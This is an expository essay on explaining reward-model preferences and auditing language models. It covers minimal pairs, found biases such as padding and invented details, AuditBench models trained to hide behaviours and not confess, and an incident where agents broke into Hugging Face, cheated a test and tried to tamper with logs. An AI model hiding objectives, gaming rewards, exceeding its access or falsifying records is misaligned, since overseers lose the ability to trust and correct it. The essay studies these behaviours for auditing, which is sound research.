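*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated program. Its accuracy was 68 percent before the update, and the user expects about 70 percent now, with some variation between runs. One answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The other adds a sentence that repeats this in different words. If a reward model scores the short answer 1.2 and the padded one 2.0, the difference of 0.8 means it predicts that people would pick the padded answer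 69 percent of the time, although the extra sentence adds no information.

Two such answers form a *minimal pair*. They serve the same purpose as the counterfactual trajectories that Wehner and colleagues used to explain learned rewards, but they are easier to make because a language model can rewrite an answer without a simulator.

An altered answer can easily differ in more than the trait being tested. Another of He and colleagues' pairs is meant to show whether a reward model favors precise statements of uncertainty. The altered answer adds that the estimate holds with "roughly 80–90% confidence", but nothing in the prompt supports that figure. If the score fell, the reward model might be penalizing the invented figure. Differences in length often confuse the comparison too. To test for vagueness, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to write a vague version of an answer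 and a more precise one of about the same length.

A single pair can also mislead by chance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) averages the difference in score over many prompts and uses rewriting models from three companies, in case one of them tends to change something else as well. The paper applies this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time.

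| Formatting added | Average change in score, mixed prompts | Average change in score, how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Someone who saw pairs from the mixed prompts would conclude that lists don't matter and then badly mispredict the scores of how-to guides. As with the delivery robot's floors, the examples have to cover the situations the viewer will make predictions about.

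A large difference isn't necessarily a flaw, since most people want a how-to guide to have a list. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favors it and a second judge prefers the answer without it. They use another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge because asking people would cost too much.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

Making a minimal pair requires deciding what to change. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a list of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. A language model rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on each attribute and the other answer to be better. The method then checks which changes reverse the reward model's preference. In two datasets with short answers, it found at least one reversal for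 each of the two answers in 69 and 80 percent of comparisons. In a third dataset, with much longer answers, the figure was 33 percent. Two simpler rewriting methods never exceeded 26 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also choose which comparison to show people. They rank the 15 attributes by their effect on the reward model over a whole dataset, then look for the single comparison whose own ranking is closest to that one. One such example compares two reward models with the same architecture but different training data. Both give a higher score to an answer that withholds private information about a phone number than to one that tries to find out who owns it. The first model reverses this order when the higher-scoring answer becomes less polite, less relevant or less assertive. The second does so only when that answer becomes less sensitive or less informative, which suggests that privacy matters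 more to its score. A viewer who saw only the original comparison couldn't have told the two models apart, just as she couldn't tell a mud penalty of 3 from one of 5 on a floor with a long detour.

A fixed list would never have included the strangest bias that Wang and colleagues found. Their program shows a language model some answers with their scores and asks what the high-scoring ones have in common. It tests the suggestions with minimal pairs, keeps the most promising and asks for variations on them. One line of suggestions developed like this:

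| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so another run might have missed the bias. A language model that never produced triple spaces during training would not have learned to use them.

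The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases. On new prompts, the reward model significantly favored 13 of them, the judge significantly disfavored 12, and 10 met both conditions. One of these 10 led to a more worrying discovery about prompts in which users asked about events that never happened. The reward model scored answers with invented details 2.52 higher on average than answers without them, while the judge preferred the invented details only 16 percent of the time. Other entries are debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would call good advice, so somebody still has to read the list and decide which preferences are mistakes.

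He and colleagues train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. To check an explanation, their program adds the supposed cause to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. If the explanation is right, the losing answer's score should rise and the winning answer's should fall. For one reward model, both scores changed as expected for 48 percent of the best explainer's explanations, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for the method with 15 fixed attributes.

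They then used the biases it had found to retrain three reward models on pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive but empty feature. One of them, RM-Mistral-7B, improved from 70.2 to 78.7 on a test of resistance to such tricks. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of this gain came from having more data. On a second test, it rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the targeted pairs and only to 70.1 with ordinary data, which is better evidence that the biases were real. These problems are also common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, although researchers had known about all three for years.

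### The highest and lowest scores

Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every *token* in each model's vocabulary as an answer, so they didn't have to guess which answers to test. Tokens are the units in which language models handle text, usually short words or parts of words. Each vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

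In the smallest of the ten models, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "felicity" 4.47. "Murderous" (−9.50) and "killers" (−9.31) were near the bottom, but so were "pathologist" and "blacks" (both −9.25). Few developers would have thought to write a minimal pair for "pathologist". Christian and colleagues found that the reward models systematically gave low scores to references to certain groups of people. They suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful answers, which would make sense if these groups' names appeared mostly in hostile text.

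The top of the ranking shows where training pushes the language model, so a mistake there is likely to end up in its answers. The bottom shows what training teaches it to avoid, possibly including any mention of some groups. These extremes don't reveal trade-offs as near-ties do. People also rarely want one-word answers, and a word that scores badly by itself might do no harm in a longer text. Christian and colleagues partly addressed the problem of one-word answers by using an optimization method to search for longer sequences with extreme scores, and they found similar biases.

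The rankings also differed greatly among reward models with similar training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the differences to this starting point. Reward models built from Meta's Llama initially favor words about agency, such as achievement, while those built from Google's Gemma favor words about communion, or closeness to others. The gap shrinks with more preference data. An explanation of one reward model may therefore be wrong about another, even if both learned from the same people's choices.

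### Turning choices into principles

The examples so far explain an existing reward model, but developers can also summarize the choices a reward model will learn from. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of written principles, a "constitution", from which a language model can best reconstruct what people chose. This resembles the problem Lage and colleagues set for policy summaries, except that the summary consists of principles instead of states and the learner is a language model. The program uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices, then merges similar principles and discards those that do badly in tests.

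Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, show that such a list is harder to use than it looks because its principles can conflict. Suppose it includes preferences for shorter answers and for answers that admit uncertainty. For the question about accuracy, one answer is "around 70%" and the other adds that results vary by about 2 points between runs. The first principle favors the short answer and the second favors the long one. The list doesn't give the relative weight of the two principles, just as a description of the delivery robot as disliking steps and mud doesn't show how many steps it will take to avoid a muddy cell.

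The list doesn't include weights for the principles, so in practice whoever applies it supplies them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a majority vote of the principles, using three datasets and six language models. They also tested a refined method that drops weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they succeed and fail.

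| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model correctly predicts people's choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote correctly predicts people's choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Both give the same answer | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so either even the refined list misses most of what determines people's choices, or those choices are very noisy. In more than a quarter of comparisons, the original list led to different answers depending on how it was applied. Two different language models voting on the same principle agreed only 73 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent when the same model voted twice.

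*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) includes the weights. Its program learns 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, and uses a language model to name them. It also estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held equal. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, a refusal lowers that chance by 31 percentage points. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train a reward model on conflicting preferences about refusals, and could see the conflict before training.

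Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The program also shows what can't be learned from a dataset. For example, if both answers in every pair take a secular point of view, people's choices don't show whether they would prefer a religious one.

### Looking for a planted objective

Neither the data nor the reward model shows what the language model ended up pursuing. To test methods for finding out, researchers can train a model to have a secret objective and see whether anyone discovers it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise from earlier that year, in which four teams of people investigated a language model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. Three of the four teams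 found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the exercise involved only one model and four teams, and researchers can't repeat it with people who already know the objective.

*AuditBench* replaces the teams with a program so that researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. It contains 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or inventing citations. The researchers instilled each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

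| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| 50 transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Many answers whose opening words a helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs and the investigator saw how the hidden model responded to all of them. When the investigator wrote the inputs itself, success stayed at about 35 percent, so the variety of examples seems to have caused the improvement. Varied examples helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations. On the hardest type, no tool improved the result by more than about 2 percentage points.

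In one case, a varied set of examples led to a good test. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator that could only chat with the models rarely noticed this. When the models wrote user messages themselves, the imaginary users often said that they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how a model treated users from different companies. This comparison is a minimal pair in which the user changes instead of the answer. The investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

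Automated auditors also invent whole scenarios. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tried to reproduce an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The language model GLM 5.2 read a description of an unwanted behavior and wrote scenarios that might provoke it. A second copy acted in them, and a third model judged the result. The method eventually reproduced all four steps of the incident, but one step took far more attempts than the rest.

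If a behavior occurs in one attempt out of 200, an auditor needs about 600 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A viewer who sees only the successful attempt learns that the model can behave this way but may conclude that it usually does, so the number of failed attempts should appear next to the example. The auditor also needs a description of the behavior beforehand, so it can't find a problem that nobody has imagined.

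### Choosing which transcripts to read

When an agent has already done something alarming, investigators don't need to invent a scenario, but the evidence may be hard to find in a very large log. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages on it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Even if all three were there every day, each would have had to read about 3,900 messages a day to get through them all, or one every seven seconds for eight hours, not counting the agents' own logs.

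Some selection was therefore unavoidable, and the company under investigation did part of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13. The choice of period affects which explanations the evidence can support. Messages from a week of coordinated cheating may show how the agents worked together, but an earlier week might be needed to show how the cheating began.

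The choice of transcripts can also affect which goal the agents seem to have had. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. According to noze, METR concluded that they were trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The break-in fits both goals, so a transcript of the most dramatic moment may not show which one the agents were pursuing. Readers need passages where the two goals would lead to different actions, such as what an agent did when it had access to the solutions but not to the scorer's code.

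METR has since proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, The Decoder reports. Reading the most serious cases first has the same weakness as summarizing a robot by its critical states, because both depend on someone's prior idea of what matters. In *AuditBench*, for example, an automated auditor called Petri ran conversations based on 106 standard instructions, scored each transcript for how concerning and how bizarre it was, and passed on the top 50. Investigators who got these transcripts did slightly worse than those who got none.

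Investigators who had read the summaries found the model deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but they found excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Many of Petri's standard instructions concern sabotage, and these investigators spent much of their effort on ideas such as self-preservation. They also asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own. If each instruction produced one transcript, the top 50 were almost half of the 106 transcripts, so the choice of scenarios probably did more harm than the ranking. Giving other investigators 50 of the 106 at random would test this.

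Seeing the right transcript wasn't always enough, either. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery and missed the hidden behavior.

A reviewer who wants to know how common a behavior is needs a random sample as well as chosen examples. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 transcripts and tampers with its records in 10 of them. If she reads 50 at random, she has about a 40 percent chance of seeing any tampering. A screening program that places 8 of the 10 among its top 50 makes the tampering hard to miss, but she might believe that the agent tampers in 16 percent of its runs rather than 1 percent.

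Records can also be false. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were fake. That figure is second-hand, but even a lower one would be a reason to compare an agent's transcripts with records it can't alter, such as those of the network it used.

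### Do people predict the model better afterwards?

Most of this evidence shows that a method can find a model's preference or hidden behavior. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the reward model prefers triple spaces, and *AuditBench* measures how often a program identifies a hidden behavior. Neither shows that a person who reads the findings can predict what the model will do next.

He and colleagues did test prediction. In 92 percent of cases, their best explanations identified which of two answers the reward model preferred, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4o's explanations. But the explainer was given the reward model's preference before writing each explanation, so an explanation could score well by revealing that preference. A more informative test would use explanations of old pairs to predict preferences in new ones. Three machine-learning researchers rated 47 features for Movva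 and colleagues, and found 41 helpful and all 47 interpretable. These ratings are opinions, and studies of people who watched summaries of Pac-Man agents and robots have already shown that such opinions are a poor measure of understanding.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) tests whether people can better predict the output of GPT-2, an early language model, after seeing why it chose one word instead of another. Researchers could run a similar test on reward models by showing one group ten minimal pairs with their scores and another group ten ordinary pairs with theirs, then asking both groups which answer in a new pair the model would score higher.

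The new pairs would have to include some where a bias conflicts with something that affects the score more. Suppose padding raises a reward model's score by 0.8 and a factual error lowers it by 3. Someone who knows only that padding raises the score will expect a padded answer with an error to score higher than a short correct one, but it will score 2.2 lower. So it is worth showing the size of each difference as well as its direction.

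A separate test would have to measure whether people can predict what the language model itself will write. Someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about the model's answers if the model never learned to pad them.
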